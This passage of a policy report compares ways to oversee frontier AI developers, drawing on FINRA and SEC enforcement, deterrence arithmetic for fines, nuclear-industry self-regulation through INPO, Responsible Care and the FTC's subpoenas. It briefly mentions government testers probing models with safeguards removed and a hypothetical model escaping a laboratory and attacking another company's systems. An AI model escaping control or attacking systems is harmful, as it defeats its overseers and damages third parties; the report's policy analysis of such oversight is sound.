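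Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. This suggests that the deadlines, rather than the source of the money, caused the harm. Even so, faster reviews may have been worthwhile overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000.

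For AI, the deadlines are more worrying than the fees. Under Google's plan, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. If they could release a model without approval when the time ran out, reviewers would face more pressure than at the FDA, where a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. The harm from rushed approval may also outweigh the harm from delay more often than it does for drugs, because a company can recall a drug but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

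### Has Congress ever given a regulator an SRO's freedom?

Thomas's case for an SRO depends partly on his claim that Congress has never given a direct regulator the same freedom over pay, funding and rule-making.

Financial regulators show that a government agency can set its own pay and operate without annual appropriations. In 1989, after the savings-and-loan crisis, Congress let the federal banking regulators set their own pay scales, and it gave the SEC similar freedom in 2002. Senior staff at these agencies can earn more than $250,000. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself through fees from those banks and needs no annual appropriation. Outside finance, a 2016 law lets the FDA pay certain scientists as much as the president's salary of $400,000.

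The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. A year later Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw. Funding outside the annual budget gives a regulator some protection from politicians, but they can still take the money away.

None of these agencies is exempt from the ordinary rule-making procedure, so Thomas could reply that they lack the full set of features. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a harder case for him. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to replace the accounting profession's self-regulation. Public companies and brokers fund it, the SEC reviews its rules for approval much as it does FINRA's, and accountants sit on its advisory groups. It paid ordinary board members about $547,000 a year before a steep cut for 2026.

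The Accounting Oversight Board is legally a private corporation, and Thomas might count it as a kind of SRO. But the SEC appoints all five members, and no more than two may be certified public accountants. Congress has thus provided market-level pay, industry money and a separate rule-making process without giving control to the firms that the board inspects.

Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million, as Thomas says, but the British institute's experience suggests that an overseer can build a strong team while paying much less. If Congress wanted to pay more, it could copy the Accounting Oversight Board.

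### Access by law and by agreement

NRC inspectors work permanently at nuclear plants, and operators must give them the same immediate access as their own employees. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members and expel those that refuse. The EU AI Office also has legal powers of this kind, but CAISI and the British institute depend on agreements with developers for access to closed models.

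Agreements can still provide substantial access. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let CAISI test what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reports.

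In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two of these collaborations, in which it cooperated more willingly than most inspectors with legal powers could expect. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. For tests of safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the internal reasoning of its monitoring system. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

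Outside testers have had less freedom in other cases. When the non-profit METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning and received OpenAI's answers to questions about training. But it could not check those answers itself, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. Google told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing the model in March 2025.

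Access also varied in 2026. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. That may reflect CAISI's smaller staff as much as its access. The US agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release, IFP reports. CAISI seems to have tested the models that the Commerce Department forced offline in June, but Transformer found that its work had little effect on the decision.

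Access by agreement works while a developer wants the tester's help. It is weakest when a developer is behind schedule, expects a bad result or disagrees about what the tester may publish. To deal with those cases, a statute that lets testers enter a developer's offices would also have to guarantee them access to versions without safeguards and to internal test results, enough time before release, and the right to report findings without the developer's approval.

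Greater access would bring security risks and added expense. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. An enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The lowest set-up estimate is about ten times CAISI's present annual funding.

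## Inspections, fines and expulsion

An overseer that finds a problem must be able to make the developer fix it. FINRA and the SEC enforce many of the same rules against the same firms, so their cases show what a private body can enforce alone and where it needs the state.

### A FINRA case from examination to court

Most FINRA cases begin with a routine examination, an investor's complaint or suspicious trading. The staff who find the problem refer it to FINRA's enforcement department, which rarely starts cases itself, according to *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026), a review that FINRA commissioned. At this stage, the firm can now meet the enforcement staff, who must update it at least every 90 days. If the staff plan to recommend charges, they normally send a Wells notice, a letter that explains the case and gives the firm 30 days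 to argue against it.

Nearly all cases against firms end in a negotiated settlement, which a separate office of FINRA staff must approve. FINRA's rules assign this approval to its National Adjudicatory Council, where people from outside the industry hold a narrow majority, but the council delegated it years ago. Eckert and Paredes suggest that the council might take some of it back. They base their advice on interviews and their own judgement, not on case data. Many of their proposals would give firms more chances to respond, which would make the process fairer but could also make it slower.

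If the firm won't settle, FINRA files a complaint and a three-person panel hears the case. A FINRA employee chairs the panel, and the other two members come mainly from the industry, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. The firm can appeal to the council, and doing so suspends the penalty until the council rules. It can then appeal to the SEC, but the penalty normally stays in force during that appeal unless the SEC decides otherwise. After that, it can appeal to a federal appeals court, which accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The D.C. Circuit (2025) applied this standard when it upheld a bar against someone who had missed the FINRA proceedings and thought FINRA should have looked harder for a current address.

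FINRA's *Decision Dismissing Remanded Causes of Action* (2025) describes a case that went through almost every stage. In 2012 FINRA examined Southeast Investments, a North Carolina brokerage, to see whether it had corrected weaknesses in how it inspected its representatives' offices. The owner, Frank Black, produced inspection records, but four former representatives told FINRA he had never inspected their offices. In 2015 FINRA charged Black and the firm with fabricating the records, lying about them and failing to supervise and keep emails. A panel heard ten witnesses in 2016. The next year it barred Black from the industry and imposed $243,000 in fines. The council upheld the bar in 2019 but cut the fines to $146,500.

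Black's appeal to the SEC took four and a half years, and the SEC refused to suspend the bar while it decided. In December 2023 it set the bar aside because FINRA had not handed over summaries of its interviews with the four representatives before the hearing, so Black's lawyer could not use them to challenge the witnesses. FINRA dropped those charges in June 2025 because witnesses were unavailable and too much time had passed. Black was still contesting the remaining $73,500 fine and FINRA's constitutional status in March 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina sent him to the Fourth Circuit (*Memorandum and Order*, 2026).

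Few cases last this long, but this one shows how several layers of review without deadlines can delay a remedy. The SEC corrected an unfair hearing only after Black had spent years outside his profession. A wrongly suspended AI model could be obsolete within a year, so an appeal that slow would be useless to its developer.

### FINRA's penalties in numbers

In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations and worked on more than 6,500 others prompted by a specific concern. The table combines that year's results from FINRA's annual report with earlier figures from its *Key Statistics*.

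| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and surrendered profits | $97.9m | $64.4m | $103.2m | $75.6m | $77.6m |
| Repayments to customers | $47.0m | $26.2m | $7.5m | $24.0m | $17.1m |
| People suspended | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| People barred | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| Firms suspended | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, 2026). A few large cases can dominate the fines. Without a single $26 million penalty against the trading company Robinhood, total fines would have been 15% lower than in 2024, by the firm's count (Chief Investment Officer, *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025,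 While Settlement Volume Rose*). The totals do not show whether cases fell because of better behaviour, more informal settlements or weaker enforcement.

FINRA punishes individuals far more often than it expels firms. Robinhood paid its fine and stayed a member. In June 2026, FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a small New York brokerage, over excessive trading. Two cases don't prove that FINRA spares large firms, but an AI SRO would have only large members, and expelling any of them would be a much bigger step than expelling a small brokerage.

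Fines could also give an SRO a financial reason to punish. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, does not base pay on them and can spend them only on four purposes, including staff training and new technology. Thomas notes that critics still see a conflict of interest and suggests that an AI statute could address it. Congress could send the money to the Treasury.

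### What only the state can do

An SEC case starts in much the same way, with an examination, a tip or suspicious trading. But once the SEC opens a formal investigation, its staff can subpoena anyone who may have evidence, including banks and customers, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

FINRA can demand evidence only from its members and people associated with them, a group that includes more than registered brokers. Eric Smith, who controlled a member firm, argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit disagreed and left in place a bar and an order to repay $130,000 to four investors, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). But a bank or customer not associated with a member can refuse FINRA's request. An AI SRO with similar powers could demand a developer's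 test results but might need its supervisor to get records from an outside contractor that ran the tests.

SEC staff also send a Wells notice before the commissioners vote on whether to bring charges. The SEC can bring a case before its own judges or sue in federal court. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it has had to sue in court when it seeks fines for securities fraud, because the defendant has a right to a jury. Smith claimed the same right in his FINRA case. The Sixth Circuit ruled that he had raised the point too late, but the majority added that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury. If courts extend *Jarkesy* to SROs, an AI SRO could lose the power to decide some of its most serious cases.

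At the SEC's request, a court can freeze a company's assets, put an outside receiver in charge and order the company to stop what it is doing. It can also make a defendant give up illegal profits. The Supreme Court recently declined to require the SEC to identify victims first, according to Law360's *SEC Disgorgement Powers Stay Intact After High Court Fight*. A similar power would suit AI safety because a developer could profit from skipping a test before anyone was hurt.

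Many SEC defendants settle, and they can now publicly deny the allegations when they do, because the SEC has dropped its policy against such denials (Law360's *Justices Turn Away Case Challenging SEC's 'Gag Rule'*). The public would learn more from a settlement over an unsafe model if the developer had to agree to a statement of facts.

FINRA can impose fines, but it cannot go to court to collect them and has to rely on the SEC, as the Sixth Circuit explained in Smith's case (published by FindLaw). A brokerage that wants to stay in business will usually pay, but someone who has left the industry has less reason to. Neither FINRA nor the SEC can send anyone to prison, because only the Justice Department and state prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In 2025 FINRA referred 1,729 cases of possible misconduct to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement.

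An essay from the Cato Institute proposes this division of labour for AI oversight, much as Hoefer does. Private bodies would test and audit, while a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to compel disclosure, punish a developer or exclude it from the market.

### What FINRA and the SEC missed

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, but he had not made the trades they described. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. The agency had carried out three examinations and two investigations without confirming his trades with an independent source.

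SEC investigators came close to catching Madoff. They asked FINRA's predecessor whether he held any stock options on a particular date and learned that he held none. This contradicted his account of his strategy, but they did not follow it up. Madoff later told the inspector general that he had expected to be caught in 2006, after he gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares.

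FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined Madoff's brokerage, but the fraud was in his investment advisory business, which only the SEC had the power to inspect. A special committee of FINRA's board accepted this in 2009, though it also found that examiners had come across facts that, in hindsight, they should have pursued.

In the second fraud, Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, many of them through a Texas brokerage that both FINRA and the SEC oversaw. SEC examiners suspected a Ponzi scheme in 1997 and again in 1998, 2002 and 2004, but the agency's enforcement lawyers made no serious effort to investigate until late 2005. The inspector general blamed this partly on pressure to bring many quick cases, which discouraged slow, complicated ones. He also found that an enforcement chief in the Fort Worth office had helped block earlier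 investigations and later did legal work for Stanford.

When the SEC sued in February 2009, a court froze Stanford's assets and appointed a receiver. Stanford received a 110-year prison sentence in 2012. FINRA could not have done any of this, but the state did not use its powers until twelve years after its own examiners had warned about Stanford.

According to the FINRA committee, at least five sources warned FINRA or its predecessor between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be fraudulent. Staff doubted that certificates from a foreign bank counted as securities, and FINRA would have had no authority over them if they did not. In 2007 FINRA fined the brokerage $10,000 over misleading sales material but did not pursue the suspected fraud.

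The SEC had authority in both cases, but it failed to check Madoff's claims or act on its own examiners' suspicions about Stanford. FINRA stopped where it thought its authority ended. Congress could avoid FINRA's problem by giving an AI SRO clear powers over a developer's subsidiaries and contractors. The SEC's problem is harder to fix by statute. To avoid it, an AI regulator would have to either rerun important tests itself or compare a developer's training records with those of its computing provider, and it would also have to reward staff for pursuing difficult cases.

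Thomas counts the small number of AI developers as an advantage, but it would only partly help, because Madoff and Stanford had both come to regulators' attention. The SEC received specific warnings about both men, and FINRA received them about Stanford.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a theory of when to punish and when to persuade. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most enforcement takes place, the regulator advises and persuades. If a firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, criminal charges, a suspended licence and finally the loss of the licence. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

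Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that some firms want to obey the law and resent a regulator that treats them as criminals, so punishing them first makes them less cooperative. Others obey only when it benefits them, and they exploit a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion. A regulator can deal with both by starting with persuasion and escalating when it fails. The threat of heavy penalties makes persuasion work, because a firm knows what will follow if it refuses.

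Intermediate penalties are important too, because a regulator whose only penalty is to close a firm will rarely use it for a modest offence, and firms know this. Similarly, William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted the exchanges to lead in regulating themselves while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to the Cato Institute essay, this arrangement did not last. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power over the SROs' rules and discipline.

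FINRA's work roughly fits the pyramid. Its Rapid Remediation programme tells firms about possible problems so that they can fix them without a formal case. In 2025 three new types of alert led to 602 fixes, according to FINRA (2026), and FINRA expelled one firm that year. These figures do not prove that the threat of expulsion produced the fixes, since many of the problems may have been technical faults that firms were glad to correct.

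Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that climbing the enforcement pyramid one step at a time may be unsuitable when the risk is catastrophic. A frontier AI developer that files a report late can get a warning first, but if it is about to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, the overseer would have to be able to impose the severest sanctions immediately. A voluntary body could not do this because it has only the lower part of the pyramid.

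### How large a fine has to be

The standard economic model of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, gives a rough idea of how heavy fines must be. Suppose a developer gains an amount G by skipping a safety test and releasing its model early. The overseer catches it with probability p and then fines it F. The developer's expected fine is p × F, so a company that cares only about money will run the test only if:

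p × F ≥ G, or F ≥ G ÷ p

Suppose G is $500 million and p is one half, so the fine has to be at least $1 billion. FINRA's fines on the entire brokerage industry in 2025 came to about 7% of that. The minimum fine would rise to $5 billion if the overseer caught only one offender in ten, and fall to $500 million if it caught every offender. Better inspection can therefore reduce the fine required.

Delay, by contrast, raises the fine needed. If the developer pays five years later and could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine has to rise from $1 billion to about $1.6 billion. The overseer could instead combine a smaller fine with an order to give up the profit. If p is one half, the fine would then need to be $500 million, on top of the $500 million profit the developer surrenders.

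The table applies the same formula to the maximum fines in current AI laws. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two revenue figures in the table are illustrative.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it would deter if p is one half |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $500,000 |
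| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $500,000, then $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act, revenue of $5 billion | $150 million | $75 million |
| EU AI Act, revenue of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | $600 million |

Only the largest developers would face a big enough fine under the EU law to deter the violation in the example, since a company needs about $33 billion in revenue for 3% of it to reach $1 billion. California's attorney general could allege several violations at once, but it would take a thousand of them to reach $1 billion. The state fines may be enough to make a company file its reports, which costs little, but they are far too small to make it delay a valuable model.

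Blocking a dangerous model would take away much of the developer's gain, so the three federal proposals do not have to rely on fines alone. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would also make a developer's potential costs grow with the harm.

The formula leaves out other things companies care about, such as their reputation, their staff's opinion of them and lawsuits from customers. These reduce the fine needed. The formula also assumes that the developer can pay, which is unlikely after a catastrophe.

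### Why expulsion means little in a voluntary body

Expulsion from FINRA usually ends a broker's business, as the *Alpine* case showed, but only because the law makes membership compulsory.

A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum could go on training and selling models the next day. If it had broken the Forum's rules to save time, expulsion would free it from them altogether. It would lose its board seat and its access to other members' warnings about security flaws, and it would suffer some embarrassment. The remaining members would no longer receive its warnings either.

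SAFA, the planned standards body, would have the same weakness unless others penalised non-members. Insurers could charge non-members more, large customers could refuse to buy from them, or the government could buy only from members. Peer pressure can also be strong in a small industry, as it is among INPO's nuclear operators. But a developer with the best model on the market could probably find customers who did not care whether it was a member.

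Compulsory membership would make expulsion a serious threat, though perhaps too drastic to use. If an AI SRO expelled one of the few leading developers, millions of customers could lose a service they relied on, and the government might lose a supplier. A supervisor would face heavy pressure to reverse the decision. Fines and limits on particular models would be more credible threats, for the reason Ayres and Braithwaite gave.

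### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI developers without a new law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and lead it to change how it designs its models.

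The subpoenas show that existing law can compel evidence about AI safety, whereas CAISI can obtain it only by agreement. They do not mean that either company broke the law.

The FTC's authority comes from a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers, so the ban can give some legal force to voluntary promises. But the FTC has few grounds for a deception claim against a developer that promises little. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that it is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This test was not written for cases in which a model escapes a laboratory and attacks another company's systems.

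The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It obtains an order requiring the company to change its behaviour and can seek fines if the company violates the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. A fine of that size would easily deter the developer in the example above, but the developer would normally have to offend twice before facing one.

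## What industry self-regulation achieves without legal force

A voluntary body has to rely on persuasion, embarrassment and self-interest. This has worked unusually well in US nuclear power, but the results in the chemical industry were mixed. The AI companies' safety pledges since 2023 look more like the chemical case.

### How INPO works

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, threatened every company that owned a reactor. An industry committee recommended a permanent institute to improve how utilities ran their plants, according to a National Academies publication, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry.

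The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates each plant about every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), which considers INPO as a model for the oil industry, describes the process. A team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other utilities who join for that one visit. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they examine operations, maintenance and engineering and watch control-room crews handle simulated events. The plant then has to say how it will fix the problems they report.

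INPO also grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5, which its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines as performance that substantially reduces the margin of safety. In a private meeting at a conference each year, INPO's president tells the chief executives every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. When the oil spill commission reported in 2011, about 40% of plants had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4.

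INPO does not publish the grades. It argues that plant staff would be less frank if outsiders could use its reports against them. That is plausible, but without the grades the public cannot tell which plants are doing badly or whether INPO grades them fairly. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, and if a utility fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

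Utilities also have a financial reason to care about their evaluations. They have told INPO to share the reports with their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). The results affect members' premiums, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO's heaviest penalty is to suspend a member. It had never done so by 2007, but said suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance and so threaten its continued operation.

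INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from the dues of its 22 members. That is more than thirty times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of INPO confronting a member concerns Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

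In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of declining performance and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. INPO followed this with a special letter, a check visit and a private meeting between Pate and the company's two top executives. In October 1986 the grade improved slightly, to a 4.

The NRC also had warnings. One of its inspectors saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and within a year the agency had proposed or imposed four fines involving staff errors, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Neither the fines nor INPO's criticism changed much.

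Then engineers from General Electric, whom the company had placed in the control room to improve standards, told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty. They had already tried telling the company's managers. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency received the information on 24 March 1987 and a week later ordered the running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. The other reactor was already shut down for refuelling.

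INPO had given Peach Bottom a 5, its lowest grade, 15 months earlier. The oil spill commission wrote in 2011 that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom's did not.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Philadelphia Electric's first recovery plan focused on the plant and its operators. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might satisfy the NRC but that any improvements were unlikely to last, because head office had not changed. In October the NRC suspended its review of the plan, partly because the company had not explained why it had failed to find and fix its own problems. INPO evaluated the plant again that autumn and again rated it 5.

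In a letter of January 1988, Pate told the board that management had received "more than ample warning" and that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer (NEIL), the plant's co-owners and the chairman of its regulator, the NRC. This was a serious step for a body that depends on confidentiality.

The chief executive and the president retired in March. The company submitted a revised plan in April, partly in response to INPO's recommendations. The NRC accepted the plan in October and gave the plant permission to restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's fine, then the largest in its history, was $1.25 million, about 1/200 of that. The NRC also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for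 33 present or former operators, its first against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

INPO had identified the underlying problem, poor management at head office, more than two years before the shutdown, but could not make the company deal with it. The NRC could close the plant, and the cost of staying closed gave the board a reason to listen to INPO. It is unclear whether the executives would have left without Pate's letter, since the NRC had also rejected the company's explanation. Either way, the case is poor evidence that self-regulation works on its own.

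### Why INPO cannot take all the credit

US nuclear plants have become much safer and more reliable since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By INPO's figures, the median output was above 91% by 2007, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

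The performance of U.S. nuclear reactors has mostly stayed high. *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top of its five categories for 2025 and the other five in the second. Scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO and the industry had to take corrective action.

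INPO's share of this improvement is difficult to measure because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and utilities replaced faulty equipment and gained experience. A 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, E&E News reports. Although such a model can show how INPO might have helped, it cannot separate INPO's contribution from the other changes.

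Competition also gave plant owners a stronger reason to avoid lost output. States were starting to open their electricity markets by the time of an NRC (1996) speech to INPO's chief executives. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) estimated that deregulation and the accompanying mergers raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mainly through shorter outages.

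The industry has also had a near miss that neither overseer prevented. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. INPO responded thoroughly, but only after the damage had occurred. It called the incident a defining moment for the industry, blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture and told every other plant to study the case.

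### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also created its main voluntary programme after a disaster, the December 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the next year, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, running hazardous processes safely and preparing for emergencies. The association could expel a company that broke them, but the oil spill commission cites research suggesting that pressure from other executives mattered more than formal sanctions.

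Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal register of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 facilities at 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. The whole industry was becoming cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, companies could use membership to protect their reputation while doing little to reduce their pollution.

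This result might partly reflect which companies joined, since those with old, dirty plants may find it harder to improve. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods designed to separate the programme's effect from companies' decisions to join. Their study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Emissions across the whole sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of reductions.

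*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found nearly the opposite for accidents. It covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 1993 and estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Accidents are much rarer than emissions and the study covered only six years, so the exact percentage is less certain than the finding that Responsible Care reduced accidents.

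A likely reason for the difference is that explosions and pollution harm different people. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and, through news coverage, harms the reputation of other chemical firms as well. Routine pollution mostly harms neighbours, who may not know which plant it came from. Cutting it costs the company money, and the pollution code set no emission limits that would have made a failure obvious. The companies therefore did more of what already served their interests, and the programme's guidance may have helped them do it.

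For most of these years members judged their own compliance. The association began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems in the 2000s, so none of the three studies shows what the programme achieved with that check in place. Evidence from another voluntary standard suggests that outside certification can help. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those independently certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut their emissions more than the others. But an auditor of this kind checks whether a company has a sound system and follows it, not whether its emissions are acceptable. An equivalent AI auditor would confirm that a developer had run its planned tests but would not judge whether the results justified release.

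### What separates the two industries

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate after an accident | Strong, because one accident can threaten every plant | Strong for major accidents, weak for routine pollution |
| Few members | Every operator belongs, 22 today | More than 100 members, with many companies outside |
| Comparable plants | Similar reactors that all make electricity | Thousands of different products and processes |
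| An insurer | Mutual insurer sees the evaluations | No shared insurer tied to the programme |
| A regulator in reserve | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforced separate rules, with little connection to the programme |

Two industries are too few to show which condition matters most, but two other failures suggest that the last one is important, since the regulator had stepped aside in both. The oil spill commission describes a voluntary SEC programme, begun in 2004, that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it during the 2008 financial crisis. Electric utilities opposed federal rules on coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

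New reactor companies are now testing whether INPO's model can survive when these conditions weaken. Of nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, according to E&E News. Another, Oklo, hoped to join this year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Many of these firms have never run a plant, and their designs differ from the large reactors that INPO knows. The NRC also plans to reduce its inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture strong. That reverses the relationship that worked at Peach Bottom, where a strong regulator made INPO harder to ignore.

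### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Frontier developers share some of the nuclear operators' vulnerability. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers how an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. A disaster could also bring harsh laws for every developer. But AI companies compete for the same customers, while for most of INPO's early history utilities sold electricity in separate territories. If the government suspends one developer's model, as US export controls in effect did to Anthropic in June 2026, rivals can win its business. Smaller incidents could therefore divide the industry, even though the threat of a catastrophe may unite it.

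Federal law also gives nuclear operators a direct financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's liability insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor it owns. AI developers have no such obligation to pay for a competitor's accident.

Safety also tends to pay at a nuclear plant. INPO's Jeff Place told E&E News that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million, so fewer emergencies mean more revenue. Some AI safety work also pays, because customers want reliable models that don't leak their data. But a developer that holds back a popular model because it might help a terrorist loses sales immediately, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were in danger.

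Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition that an industry have few members, since about five US companies train the most capable models. But INPO includes every US nuclear plant operator, while the Frontier Model Forum does not include xAI or the Chinese companies that release the strongest open-weight models. SAFA, the planned standards body, might begin with even fewer members than the Forum.

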